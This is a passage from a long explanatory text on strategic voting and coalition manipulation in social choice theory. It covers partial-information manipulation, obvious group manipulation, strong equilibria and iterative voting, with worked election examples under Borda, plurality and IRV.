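For a more realistic test, Lu and colleagues used ballots from the nine-candidate Dublin West race in the 2002 Irish election. They fitted a statistical model to 3,000 of the 29,989 ballots, to represent what a coalition might learn from intensive surveys. A coalition of ten used 500 profiles drawn from this model to choose its Borda ballots. The researchers then tried those ballots on 1,000 electorates of 100 to 1,000 sincere voters, drawn from the real complete rankings. The coalition often succeeded when its target was the candidate with the best or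 second-best expected position, and much less often when the target was fifth.

A repeat of the experiment used six candidates and a Mallows model, in which a ranking becomes less likely as it orders more pairs of candidates differently from a reference ranking. The parameter φ controls how much voters differ, and φ = 1 gives impartial culture. The table gives the ten-member coalition's chance of success.

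| Model and target | 100 sincere voters | 200 | 400 | 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ = 0.6, second in the reference ranking | 46% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| φ = 0.8, second in the reference ranking | 68% | 41% | 13% | 5% |
| φ = 0.8, third in the reference ranking | 41% | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| φ = 1, any candidate | 46% | 34% | 21% | 17% |

These figures overstate what false ballots achieve. Lu and colleagues count a success whenever T wins with the coalition's ballots but would have lost if the coalition had not voted. Members whose true favourite is T would give T just as many points by voting truthfully, so lying helps them only by changing how they rank T's rivals.

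Lu and colleagues also measured the harm to sincere voters by how much the winner's Borda score among those voters fell. The average loss never exceeded about 4%, even when manipulators made up nearly a tenth of the electorate. They conclude that manipulation may be a less serious problem than commonly believed. The coalition's small size partly explains the low loss. With nine candidates, ten manipulators can make up a gap of at most 80 points, while the winner among 100 sincere voters has at least 400, so the loss could not have exceeded 20%.

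### Lies that cannot backfire

Some voters may have no probabilities for the other ballots, or may refuse to take any risk. For them, *Dominating Manipulations in Voting with Partial Information* (Conitzer, Walsh and Xia, 2011) models a voter's knowledge as an information set, which contains every profile of the other ballots that the voter considers possible. A false ballot is a dominating manipulation if, compared with the truthful ballot, it gives the voter a better winner in at least one of these profiles and a worse winner in none.

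Suppose a voter in a 100-voter plurality election, with ties broken alphabetically, ranks C>B>A. The voter knows that 45 others will vote for A and 35 for B, but not how the other 19 will vote. C can get at most 20 votes and so cannot win. Voting for B never gives the voter a worse result than voting for C, and it elects B if A and B would otherwise tie, so it is a dominating manipulation. The same reasoning applies to a coalition of 20 voters with this ranking who know only that 45 outsiders will vote for A and ten for B. Even if the other 25 outsiders all vote for C, C only ties with A and loses the tie-break. All 20 can therefore safely vote for B, who could get up to 55 votes and win.

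A voter's scope for manipulation depends heavily on how much they know about the other votes. With no information about them, there is no dominating manipulation under Borda or any rule that always elects the Condorcet winner. The same holds for every scoring rule when there are at least 6(m−2) other voters, where m is the number of candidates (18 other voters for five candidates). Conitzer, Walsh and Xia add that under most rules it is also harmless to reveal who is currently winning. Revealing the current scores is not always harmless, because under most scoring rules a voter may be able to see from them that a favourite is too far behind to win.

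With full information, the question is just whether a single voter can manipulate, which is easy to answer for most rules. Conitzer, Walsh and Xia studied the cases in between, where the voter knows how each other voter ranks most, but not all, pairs of candidates. Deciding whether a dominating manipulation exists is then NP-hard for Borda, Copeland, maximin and the cup. For Borda and maximin, it is hard even if each ballot has at most four unknown pairs. The problem stays easy for plurality and veto. Conitzer, Walsh and Xia therefore suggest limiting what voters know about one another's ballots as a promising way to prevent strategic voting.

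The proof for Borda weakens this suggestion. It concerns whether one particular lie dominates the truth. A voter who ranks W>C>D considers swapping C and D, in a construction where D can never win. The swap takes a point from C, and the only change it can make is to elect W, the voter's favourite, instead of C. The lie therefore never harms the voter. It is hard to compute whether C could win in any of the possible profiles, and so whether the lie could ever help, but a voter who sees that the lie is harmless can use it without knowing this.

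### Optimists, pessimists and opportunists

Dey, Misra and Narahari (2018), in *Complexity of Manipulation with Partial Information in Voting*, brought coalitions into this model. The coalition wants to elect T and knows only part of each outsider's ranking. Each way of filling in the missing comparisons is a completion, and there are three versions of the coalition's problem:

- Weak manipulation asks for ballots that elect T in at least one completion.
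- Strong manipulation asks for ballots that elect T in every completion.
- Opportunistic manipulation asks for ballots that elect T in every completion where any ballots of the coalition could do so.

Suppose that in a plurality election 40 outsiders will certainly vote for A, 30 will certainly vote for B, and ten will vote for one or the other. If a coalition of 20 votes for B, B gets at least 50 votes and A at most 50. B loses only if all ten choose A, because A then wins the tie alphabetically. A coalition of 21 has a strong manipulation, because B wins however the ten vote. A coalition of 11 succeeds if at least five of the ten choose B. No other ballots would help B more, so this manipulation is opportunistic but not strong.

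Under Borda, the best ballot can depend on information the manipulator lacks. Take one manipulator, one outsider and three candidates, and let T win all ties. The manipulator knows that the outsider ranks T last, but not how the outsider orders A and B. If the outsider votes A>B>T, the ballot T>B>A leaves all three candidates with two points, and T wins. If the outsider votes B>A>T, the manipulator needs T>A>B instead. Each ballot is a weak manipulation, but neither works in both cases, so no opportunistic manipulation exists.

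The table shows how hard each problem is for one manipulator with partial knowledge. "Hard" means that no fast method solves every case unless P equals NP.

| Rule | Dominating | Weak | Opportunistic | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality, veto | easy | easy | easy | easy |
| Borda, maximin | hard | hard | hard | easy |
| Copeland | hard | hard, except perhaps when a tie counts as half a win | hard | hard |
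| IRV, ranked pairs | hard | hard | hard | hard |

Manipulation is hard in every case under IRV and ranked pairs because it is hard even with full information about the other votes. For coalitions of two or more, strong manipulation is also hard under Borda and maximin, for the same reason. Under Bucklin, and under k-approval with k of at least two, weak and opportunistic manipulation are hard, but strong manipulation is easy for a single voter.

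Weak manipulation is hard for one Borda voter because a voter with an unknown ballot can stand in for an ally. Suppose a coalition of two wants candidate T to win. Dey and colleagues treat one member as an outsider whose ballot is unknown except that it ranks T first. The other member then has a weak manipulation exactly when the two together could elect T, because a weak manipulation only has to work for some way of completing the unknown ballot. The proof by Conitzer, Sandholm and Lang uses the same substitution, with random ballots instead of unknown ones.

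Dey and colleagues conclude that computational hardness remains a valid obstacle to manipulation, but the table only partly supports this. A cautious voter wants to solve the strong version of the problem, which is the computationally easy one under Borda and maximin. The main protection against such a voter is that ballots guaranteed to elect T seldom exist when much about the other votes is unknown.

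### Polls and observed ballots

Another way to measure a voter's knowledge is to count the ballots they have seen. Hartman, Segal-Halevi and Tao (2025), in *It's Not All Black and White*, call a lie safe if, given the reports the liar has seen, it cannot hurt the liar whatever the remaining participants report. Their RAT-degree (from "risk-avoiding truthfulness") is the smallest number of other participants' reports that, once seen, can give a participant a safe and possibly profitable lie. If no number is enough, the degree is n, the number of participants.

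The measure applies beyond voting. In an auction where the highest bidder pays their own bid, the degree is zero. A bidder who offers exactly what the item is worth to them gains nothing even if they win, so bidding slightly less never hurts them and may help, whatever the others bid.

For voting rules that use only first choices, *Safe manipulation of tops-only voting rules* gives an upper limit of half the number of voters, rounded up. The limit applies if the rule treats voters alike, elects any unanimous favourite and still elects the same winner when another voter switches to that candidate. Rules that also elect any candidate ranked first by a majority, such as plurality, reach the limit.

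With 100 voters, the limit is 50. Suppose a voter who ranks C>A>B has seen 50 votes for B. C can get at most 50 votes and would lose the tie, so B always wins if the voter is truthful. Voting for A is safe, and it elects A if all 49 unseen voters also choose A. The voter can therefore find a safe lie after seeing 50 votes, but it almost never succeeds. The measure reflects the best case for the manipulator, not how likely the lie is to succeed. In a typical election, a voter may have to see many more ballots before finding a safe lie.

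A rule can be manipulable in few profiles and still require little information to manipulate. One such rule elects a candidate only if all voters put that candidate first, and otherwise keeps a status quo S. When there are more voters than candidates, no rule that uses only first choices, treats voters alike and lets every candidate win can be manipulated by a single voter in fewer profiles. Yet a voter who ranks A>B>S and learns that one other voter has chosen B can safely misreport B as their first choice, because A can no longer win and a vote for B either helps to elect B or leaves S in place. Knowing one other vote is enough, so the rule's degree is one for any number of voters.

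The degree also distinguishes between rules that are equally strategy-proof when preferences fit their domain. If voters may have any preferences, the degree of a median rule with n−1 fixed ballots is one more than the number of fixed ballots at the bottom or the top of the scale, whichever is smaller. For the three councillors who choose a parks budget, the ordinary median has a degree of two, because it is equivalent to having one fixed ballot at 0 and one at 100. If the fixed ballots are at 30 and 35, the degree is one. When voters choose a set of objects by quotas, and an object needs q votes, the degree is the smallest value of q or n−q+1 across all the objects. With nine voters, a quota of five for every object gives a degree of five, but requiring unanimity for one object reduces it to one.

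As Berker and colleagues point out, driving like-minded neighbours to the polls instead of lying requires no knowledge of the other votes.

Voters usually see polls, not individual ballots. In *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024) tested what a single voter could do with a poll by training more than 100,000 neural networks to vote strategically. Each network received one voter's utilities for the candidates and one kind of summary of the electorate, such as the number of first places for each candidate, the size of every head-to-head margin or the sincere winner. It assigned a probability to each possible ranking, and the voter cast the most probable one. The study compared eight voting rules in elections with 5 to 21 voters and three to six candidates.

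Networks with limited information gained a lot by manipulating Borda. They did poorly against IRV, although a voter with full information could often gain under it. This is probably because the best IRV ballot depends on both the first-place counts and where ballots go after each elimination, and none of the six summaries contained both. Across the three random models of preferences that Holliday and colleagues used, maximin and Split Cycle were the least manipulable rules overall. Split Cycle discards the weakest victory in every cycle of head-to-head results and elects whoever is then undefeated.

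Manipulability rates don't measure how much a poll helps a manipulator, and the experiment shows that this can differ greatly between rules that a fully informed voter could manipulate equally often. But the networks were simple, so their failure to manipulate IRV is weak evidence about what a stronger program could learn. A coalition could also do more with the same poll than one voter can.

### Knowing nothing about the outsiders

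A coalition that has no information about the outsiders can still work out what its own ballots make possible. The option set of a coalition's joint ballots is the set of candidates who could win once the coalition has cast them, over all the ways the outsiders might vote. Arribillaga and colleagues define an obvious group manipulation as a joint misreport that meets at least one of these conditions:

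- Some candidate who could win if the coalition votes truthfully is worse, for every member, than every candidate who could win after the misreport.
- Some candidate who could win after the misreport is better, for every member, than every candidate who could win if the coalition votes truthfully.

For a coalition of one, this is obvious manipulation, a concept that Peter Troyan and Thayer Morrill introduced in 2020. The members of a larger coalition know one another's preferences and can commit to their ballots.

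For example, in a plurality election with seven voters, a coalition might consist of two voters who rank A>B>C and two who rank B>A>C. The coalition's members know nothing about the other three voters.

| Outsiders' votes | Winner if the coalition is truthful | Winner if all four vote for B |
|---|---|---|
| Three for C | C, by 3 to 2 to 2 | B |
| Three for B | B | B |
| Three for A | A | B |
| One for A, two for C | A, by 3 to 2 to 2 | B |

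The option set is {A, B, C} if all four members vote truthfully and {B} if they all vote for B. The misreport meets the first condition because it removes C, which all four consider worse than B, the only outcome still possible.

An obvious manipulation is not necessarily safe. In the last two rows, the members who rank A first would have got their favourite by voting truthfully. Voting for A together would be just as obvious a manipulation, so the definition does not settle which of the two candidates the coalition should support, and its members must also agree on that.

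The rule that keeps a status quo S unless everyone votes for the same alternative illustrates the second condition. Suppose one voter ranks A>B>S and another ranks B>A>S. If both vote truthfully, S is certain to win. If both vote for A, then A wins when all the outsiders also vote for A, and both voters prefer A to S. Neither voter has an obvious manipulation alone, because either the voter's favourite or S could still win after a truthful vote.

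Option sets show which outcomes each joint ballot allows, but not which outcome of the truthful ballot is paired with which outcome of the misreport for given outside votes. Arribillaga and colleagues proved that, with at least three candidates, the misreports meeting either condition, called obvious group manipulations, are exactly those that benefit every member in some profile under every voting rule with the same option sets. If the first condition holds, then in any profile where truthful voting elects the bad candidate, all members are better off with whoever the misreport elects. The second condition works in the same way, starting from the good candidate. If neither holds, one can construct a rule with the same option sets under which the misreport never benefits all the members, and the coalition cannot rule this out.

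### Which rules escape

If a voting rule uses only first choices and has at least three candidates, each of whom can win, it is free of obvious group manipulations only if it is a dictatorship. Dictatorships are also the only group strategy-proof rules of this kind, so the same rules are fully protected whether or not a coalition knows how outsiders will vote.

The proof starts from a condition that every rule without obvious manipulations must meet. If a coalition can exclude C with some set of ballots, then it must also exclude C with any set in which no ballot puts C first. Plurality violates this condition in the seven-voter election, where the coalition can exclude C by uniting behind B, but its truthful ballots leave C possible even though none of them puts C first. Arribillaga and colleagues show that, under this condition, the voters who put the winner first always include a group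 that can elect that winner however everyone else votes. A coalition that wants another winner contains none of these voters, because they already have their favourite, so it cannot change the result. The rule is therefore group strategy-proof, and by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem it must be a dictatorship.

Rules that use the lower places on the ballot rarely avoid obvious group manipulations. With at least three voters and at least three candidates, such manipulations exist under every rule that elects any candidate whom more than half the voters put first, except possibly when there are exactly four voters and three candidates. These rules include IRV and every rule that always elects the Condorcet winner when there is one.

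For example, suppose that three of seven voters rank A>B>C, two rank B>C>A and two rank C>A>B. Whoever wins, at least four voters prefer the same other candidate. If A wins, the last two groups prefer C. When these four vote truthfully, A can win, but when they all rank C first, C is certain to win, so ranking C first is an obvious manipulation. Likewise, if B wins, the first and last groups can force A's election, and if C wins, the first two can force B's. With more than three candidates, the same result holds if every voter ranks the others below these three.

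This argument needs any two of the three groups to form a majority, which is impossible with four voters. If there are four candidates, a cycle of four rankings works instead. The exception is four voters with three candidates, where Arribillaga and colleagues proved that a scoring rule with weights 1, t and 0 has no obvious group manipulation exactly when t is at least one half and less than two-thirds. This range includes Borda, where t is one half.

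Under plurality, a coalition may have to misreport to be sure of defeating a candidate. Suppose two of the four voters rank A>B>C and B>A>C, and ties are broken alphabetically. If these two vote truthfully and both outsiders vote for C, C wins with two votes to one each for A and B. If the pair both vote for A, A at least ties for first place and wins any tie. Under Borda, the pair's truthful ballots already give A and B three points each and C none. The outsiders can raise C to at most four points, and then A or B also has at least four. Since C loses any tie, the pair can exclude C without lying.

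### How large the coalition must be

The coalitions in these proofs are large. Under a rule that elects any majority favourite, a coalition with fewer than half the voters never has an obvious manipulation, because the other voters can elect any candidate and so every option set contains all the candidates. With n voters, the smallest coalition that has an obvious manipulation contains (n+1)/2 members if n is odd, for example four of seven, and either n/2 or n/2+1 if n is even. Under plurality, it contains half the voters, rounded up.

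Other rules can protect against larger groups. Suppose one designated voter decides the election unless all the others agree on a different candidate. This rule is almost a dictatorship, but no coalition that leaves out at least two voters has an obvious manipulation under it. With seven voters, this means that no group of up to five has one.

When the number of voters is odd, the median rule protects against obvious manipulation by coalitions no better than plurality does. Under voting by quotas, where an object needs q of n votes to be chosen, no coalition of up to q−1 or n−q members, whichever is smaller, has an obvious manipulation. If quotas differ between objects, the smallest of these limits applies to the whole rule. With nine voters, a quota of five protects against coalitions of up to four, while a quota of six protects only against coalitions of up to three.

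These thresholds are reassuring only if coalitions know nothing about the other votes. In the 100-voter plurality election, the 20 supporters of C then have no obvious manipulation, since any of the three candidates could win whatever they report. If a reliable poll shows 45 votes for A and 35 for B, they know enough to vote for B. A coalition above the threshold can manipulate without a poll, but it already has the votes to elect whomever it agrees on. Its members misreport to unite behind a compromise instead of splitting their votes, as the 55 voters who rank A last could do in the same election.

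## When the other voters respond

Other voters may learn of a coalition's plan from a poll or a public appeal and change their own ballots in response. The manipulation then lasts only if the voters who dislike the new result cannot counter it effectively.

Game theorists call a set of ballots, one for each voter, a Nash equilibrium if no voter can change only their own ballot and get a winner they prefer. It is a strong equilibrium if no coalition of any size can change only its members' ballots and get a winner they all prefer. The ballots in an equilibrium may be false, but voters judge the winner by their true rankings.

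Nash equilibrium rules out very little in a large election. In the 100-voter plurality election, truthful ballots form a Nash equilibrium, because A leads B by ten votes and no single voter can close the gap. The ballots also form a Nash equilibrium if all 100 voters choose C, although 80 of them prefer B to C. Neither set of ballots is a strong equilibrium, since a coalition could elect B in both cases.

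### A manipulation that lasts and one that does not

In that election, 45 voters rank A>B>C, 35 rank B>C>A and 20 rank C>B>A. If C's 20 supporters vote for B, B wins by 55 to 45. Only A's supporters are worse off than before, and nothing they do can change the result. If only 11 of C's supporters switch, B wins by 46 to 45, and A's supporters can change the result only by electing C, whom they like least. Both sets of ballots are strong equilibria.

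Suppose that 35 voters rank A>B>C, 33 rank B>C>A and 32 rank C>A>B. A wins on truthful plurality ballots, but each group in turn has a reason to act.

| Change | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone votes truthfully | 35 | 33 | 32 | A |
| Four of B's supporters vote for C | 35 | 29 | 36 | C |
| Eight of A's supporters vote for B | 27 | 37 | 36 | B |
| Eleven of C's supporters vote for A | 38 | 37 | 25 | A |

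Each group moves when its last choice is winning, and after three moves A leads again. B's supporters can then start again, because 14 more of them can elect C by 39 to 38.

A bigger first move doesn't settle the election either. If all 33 of B's supporters vote for C, C has 65 votes and A's supporters can't change the winner alone. But if they vote for B, B's supporters will go back to voting for B, their favourite, who wins with 68 votes. The supporters of A and C, 67 in all, prefer A to B and can elect A. The supporters of B and C, 65 in all, can then elect C again. Whoever wins, at least 65 voters prefer the same other candidate and can elect that candidate by voting together, so no strong equilibrium exists.

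### Strong equilibria elect Condorcet winners

The two elections differ because B is the Condorcet winner in the first, and the second has none. Under plurality with an odd number of voters, a strong equilibrium exists exactly when there is a Condorcet winner. If W is the Condorcet winner and everyone votes for W, the voters who prefer any given rival to W are a minority, so they can't elect that rival. Conversely, if X wins but a majority prefers Y to X, that majority can elect Y, so the ballots are not a strong equilibrium.

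Sertel and Sanver (2004), in *Strong equilibrium outcomes of voting games are the generalized Condorcet winners*, proved this for every rule that treats all voters alike and elects any candidate whom more than half of them put first. Plurality, plurality with runoff and IRV all qualify, given a fixed tie-break. When the number of voters is even, a candidate whom more than half the voters prefer to each rival can always win in a strong equilibrium, and a candidate cannot if more than half prefer some rival. A candidate who ties with some rival and loses to none may or may not be able to win in one.

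Borda doesn't satisfy the second condition, because it can fail to elect a majority's favourite. With an odd number of voters, only a Condorcet winner can win in a strong equilibrium under Borda. But the theorem guarantees such an equilibrium only if, for each rival, fewer than about one voter in m prefers that rival to the Condorcet winner, where m is the number of candidates. Suppose every ballot in a three-candidate election ranks W first and Y second. Each ballot gives W a lead of one point over Y, but a voter who switches to ranking Y first and W last gives Y a lead of two. A little over a third of the voters can therefore elect Y. W's supporters could rank Y last to guard against this, but that would move the other rival up.

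We can infer little about the quality of a rule from the theorem. Sertel and Sanver note that it also holds for a rule that elects the candidate whom the most voters rank last. Voters under that rule give last place to the candidate they want to win, and a majority can still elect anyone it likes.

For elections without a Condorcet winner, they use a weaker standard. A candidate meets it at threshold q if fewer than q voters prefer any given rival to that candidate. With n voters and m candidates, at least one candidate always meets the standard if q is greater than n(m−1)/m. For 100 voters and three candidates, the smallest such q is 67. In the cyclic election, only A meets the standard at 67, since 65 voters prefer C to A, while 67 prefer A to B and 68 prefer B to C.

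Requiring a large majority can therefore stop the cycle. Suppose a candidate needs 67 first-place votes to win, and A wins by default if nobody gets them. No coalition can then remove A, because at most 65 voters agree on a replacement. But this depends on which candidate is the default. If it is C, 68 voters can elect B, 67 can replace B with A, and 65 can bring back C by withdrawing their votes from A.

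Strong equilibrium also assumes that coalition members keep their agreement. In an example of Sertel and Sanver's, with the candidates renamed, three voters rank A>B>C, B>A>C and C>A>B, and C wins ties under plurality. If all three vote for B, the first and third voters could elect A by switching together. But once the first has switched, the third does better by voting for C, who then wins a three-way tie. If the first voter foresees this, B still wins, even though a majority prefers A, the Condorcet winner. Theorists call such a result coalition-proof, because in every coalition that could overturn it, some members would gain by breaking the agreement.

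### Threats and counter-threats

A coalition may decide not to manipulate if it expects other voters to respond. Pattanaik (1976) considered this possibility in *Counter-threats and strategic manipulation under voting schemes*. A threat is a coalition's plan to change the result of truthful voting, and a counter-threat is a reply that other voters could make.

In the earlier Borda election, B wins with 114 points to A's 108 and C's 78. If ten of the 40 voters who rank A>B>C vote A>C>B, A wins with 108 points to B's 104 and C's 88. But the 22 voters who rank B>C>A can respond by all voting C>B>A. C then wins with 110 points, and the ten manipulators get their last choice. The 22 have a reason to carry out this counter-threat because they prefer C to A.

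No counter-threat can deter voters whose last choice is already winning, such as B's supporters in the cyclic election, because no reply can leave them worse off. A counter-threat may also provoke a reply, as it might in the Borda election, where 72 voters prefer B to C. An analysis that stops after one reply therefore needs a reason for stopping there. Sengupta (1978), in *On a Difficulty in the Analysis of Strategic Voting*, argued that the equilibrium concepts of the time were inadequate for analysing strategic voting and proposed a different framework.

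Voters can also misreport in advance to protect the truthful result from someone else's manipulation. *Gibbard–Satterthwaite Games for k-Approval Voting Rules* (Grandi, Hughes and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which four voters put A, B, W and D first under plurality, and W wins the tie. The first two voters both rank W last, so either would gain by voting for the other's favourite, which would then win. The fourth voter, who ranks W second, can prevent this by voting for W, which then has two votes and still wins if either of the first two switches. Grandi and colleagues call this voter a countermanipulator.

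### Games between potential manipulators

If every voter is a player, the game has many implausible Nash equilibria, such as 100 votes for C in the first election. Slinko and White call going from one strategic voter to an entirely strategic electorate "too big a jump". A Gibbard–Satterthwaite game is between the two. Its players are the voters who could each gain by casting a false ballot if everyone else voted truthfully. Each player chooses between the truthful ballot and one or more of those false ballots, and the remaining voters vote truthfully.

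*Cognitive Hierarchy and Voting Manipulation* (Elkind, Grandi and colleagues, 2017) gives an example under 2-approval, where each voter's top two candidates get a point. Two voters rank B>C>A, one ranks A>C>B and one C>B>A. C wins with four points to B's three and A's one. If one of the first two voters reports B>A>C, B ties with C and wins the alphabetical tie-break. If both do, A ties with B and wins, which is their worst result. The game has two Nash equilibria, and in each, exactly one of these two voters lies. Both want the same winner, but without communication neither knows which of them should lie.

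Grandi and colleagues proved that such a game always has a Nash equilibrium under plurality. In one equilibrium, a single player votes for the candidate with the most truthful votes among those some player could elect, using the tie-break if necessary, while the others vote truthfully. No other player can change the result, because each can add only one vote to a rival who started no higher.

Under 2-approval, an equilibrium may not exist. In one example with three voters, one votes truthfully, one wants to elect N and one wants to elect B. To do so, the last two must each approve their own candidate, and can give their second approval to either M or X. If both choose the same candidate, that candidate wins; otherwise B wins. The supporter of N prefers M and X to B and so wants to match the other's choice. The supporter of B wants to avoid a match, so one of them always has a reason to change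 their vote.

Both could avoid the problem by giving their second approval to a candidate they already approve truthfully. Grandi and colleagues found that equilibria always exist under 2-approval if the players rule out such needlessly risky ballots. The failure is therefore weak evidence that small groups of manipulators will be unable to reach an equilibrium. The model is also of little use for large elections. The game has no players in either 100-voter example because no single voter can change the truthful result.

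### Changing ballots one at a time

In iterative voting, everyone can see the current count, and voters take turns changing their ballots until nobody wants to. Each voter reacts only to the current result, without predicting what others will do next. A voter may move several times, whereas players in a Gibbard–Satterthwaite game each choose once, all at the same time.

Suppose three voters rank A>B>C, three B>C>A and three C>A>B, and ties go to the earlier letter. Under plurality, A wins the three-way tie. One of B's supporters then switches to C, who wins with four votes to A's three and B's two. A's supporters would prefer B, but one more vote would bring B only to three, so the process stops. Six of the nine voters prefer B to C, though, and two of A's supporters could elect B on the tie-break by switching together. Iterative voting lets only one voter move at a time, so it can stop even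 in an election that has no strong equilibrium.

Reshef Meir and colleagues showed in 2010 that under plurality this process always stops if each voter who changes their ballot switches to their favourite among the candidates they can then elect. Reyhani and Mark Wilson later proved a similar result for veto and found that voters can keep changing their ballots forever under Borda.

Groups of voters can also change their votes. Sertel and Sanver retell an account by Rowland Hill, the postal reformer, of pupils at his father's school who elected a committee by standing beside the boy they liked best. Some members of the largest groups saw that their favourite didn't need them all and moved to help another candidate, while supporters of an unpopular boy left him for their next choice. By the end, only two or three boys disliked everyone elected. Sertel and Sanver argue that if such a procedure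 were used to elect a single winner and it stopped, it would stop at a strong equilibrium.

### When the assumption of truthful outsiders is fair

Bachrach and colleagues assume that voters outside the coalition vote truthfully, partly because these voters may not notice the coalition. The assumption is also harmless if they notice but can't do anything about it, as when C's supporters elect B in the first election. More generally, if a majority votes for the Condorcet winner under plurality, no coalition that wants to change the result has enough votes to do so.

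The model is less reliable when a coalition displaces a Condorcet winner. In the earlier example, one of three voters gets A elected instead of the Condorcet winner C, but the other two both prefer C to A. If they both rank C first, any rule that always elects a candidate ranked first by a majority will elect C. The manipulation succeeds only if they don't find out in time or can't coordinate.

When there is no Condorcet winner, the model correctly predicts that some coalition can manipulate, but it can't predict who will finally win, because that depends on who moves last. This problem seems to be rare in practice, since almost every profile in Durand's data has a Condorcet winner.

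How many outsiders actually respond is an empirical question. Elkind and colleagues rank voters by how far ahead they think. Level-0 voters are truthful, level-1 voters choose the best reply to an electorate of truthful voters, and level-2 voters allow for both level-0 and level-1 voters. A coalition reasons at level 1 if it expects all outsiders to be truthful. Elkind and colleagues cite the Florida votes for Ralph Nader in 2000 as evidence that many voters are at level 0, since a strategic voter in such a close election would have chosen Gore or Bush. Lagerspetz (1993), in *Social Choice in the Real World*, found very little empirical evidence on strategic voting and quotes a study by B. E. Rasch that found it "almost non-existent" in the Norwegian parliament. However, opponents of the Conservatives in Scotland voted tactically on a large scale, so the assumption that outsiders are truthful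 may suit some electorates and not others.

Outsiders who respond can also be misled. Blin and Satterthwaite (1977), in *On Preferences, Beliefs, and Manipulation within Voting Situations*, proved that under every non-dictatorial procedure, a voter's best ballot sometimes depends on beliefs about the other voters' preferences. Someone who spreads false beliefs can therefore change how others vote. In the first election, if C's supporters were already moving to B, A's supporters would benefit from persuading B's supporters that C was the stronger challenger. A could then win, as in the earlier case of two coalitions acting at once.

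### Whether strategic voting helps the Condorcet winner

Plurality and IRV sometimes fail to elect a Condorcet winner when everyone votes truthfully, but under both rules only a Condorcet winner can win in a strong equilibrium, apart from ties. Strategic voting by everyone could therefore correct this failure, as it does when C's supporters elect B. For this to happen, voters need to know one another's preferences and be able to coordinate.

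Repeated ballots may make coordination easier. In *Sequential Elimination vs. Instantaneous Voting*, Bag, Sabourian and Winter (2007) studied procedures that remove one candidate at a time and hold a new vote after each removal. They found that strategic voters then elect the Condorcet winner in the only equilibrium, while single-round rules may not. In the first election, B would win a final against either rival, and C would beat A. The first ballot therefore decides between B, who wins if kept in, and C, who wins if B is removed. Since 80 of the 100 voters prefer B to C, they have good reason to keep B in.

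Voters have less help coordinating in a single plurality ballot. Myatt (2007), in *On the Theory of Strategic Voting*, modelled voters who must unite behind one of two challengers to defeat a candidate they dislike, but have only private and imperfect information about which challenger is stronger. In the model's only equilibrium, some voters abandon their preferred challenger, but coordination is incomplete. Strategic voting by others reduces each voter's incentive to vote strategically, which limits the movement towards one challenger.

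Bouton (2012), in *A Theory of Strategic Voting in Runoff Elections*, found that when voters are strategic, the candidate who loses every head-to-head comparison may win systematically under runoff systems that let someone win outright in the first round with less than half the votes. With a threshold of 40%, A would win the 100-voter election outright on truthful ballots, although 55 voters rank A last. Those 55 could prevent this by uniting behind B, but they would have to do so in the first round, whereas a 50% threshold would give them a second ballot.
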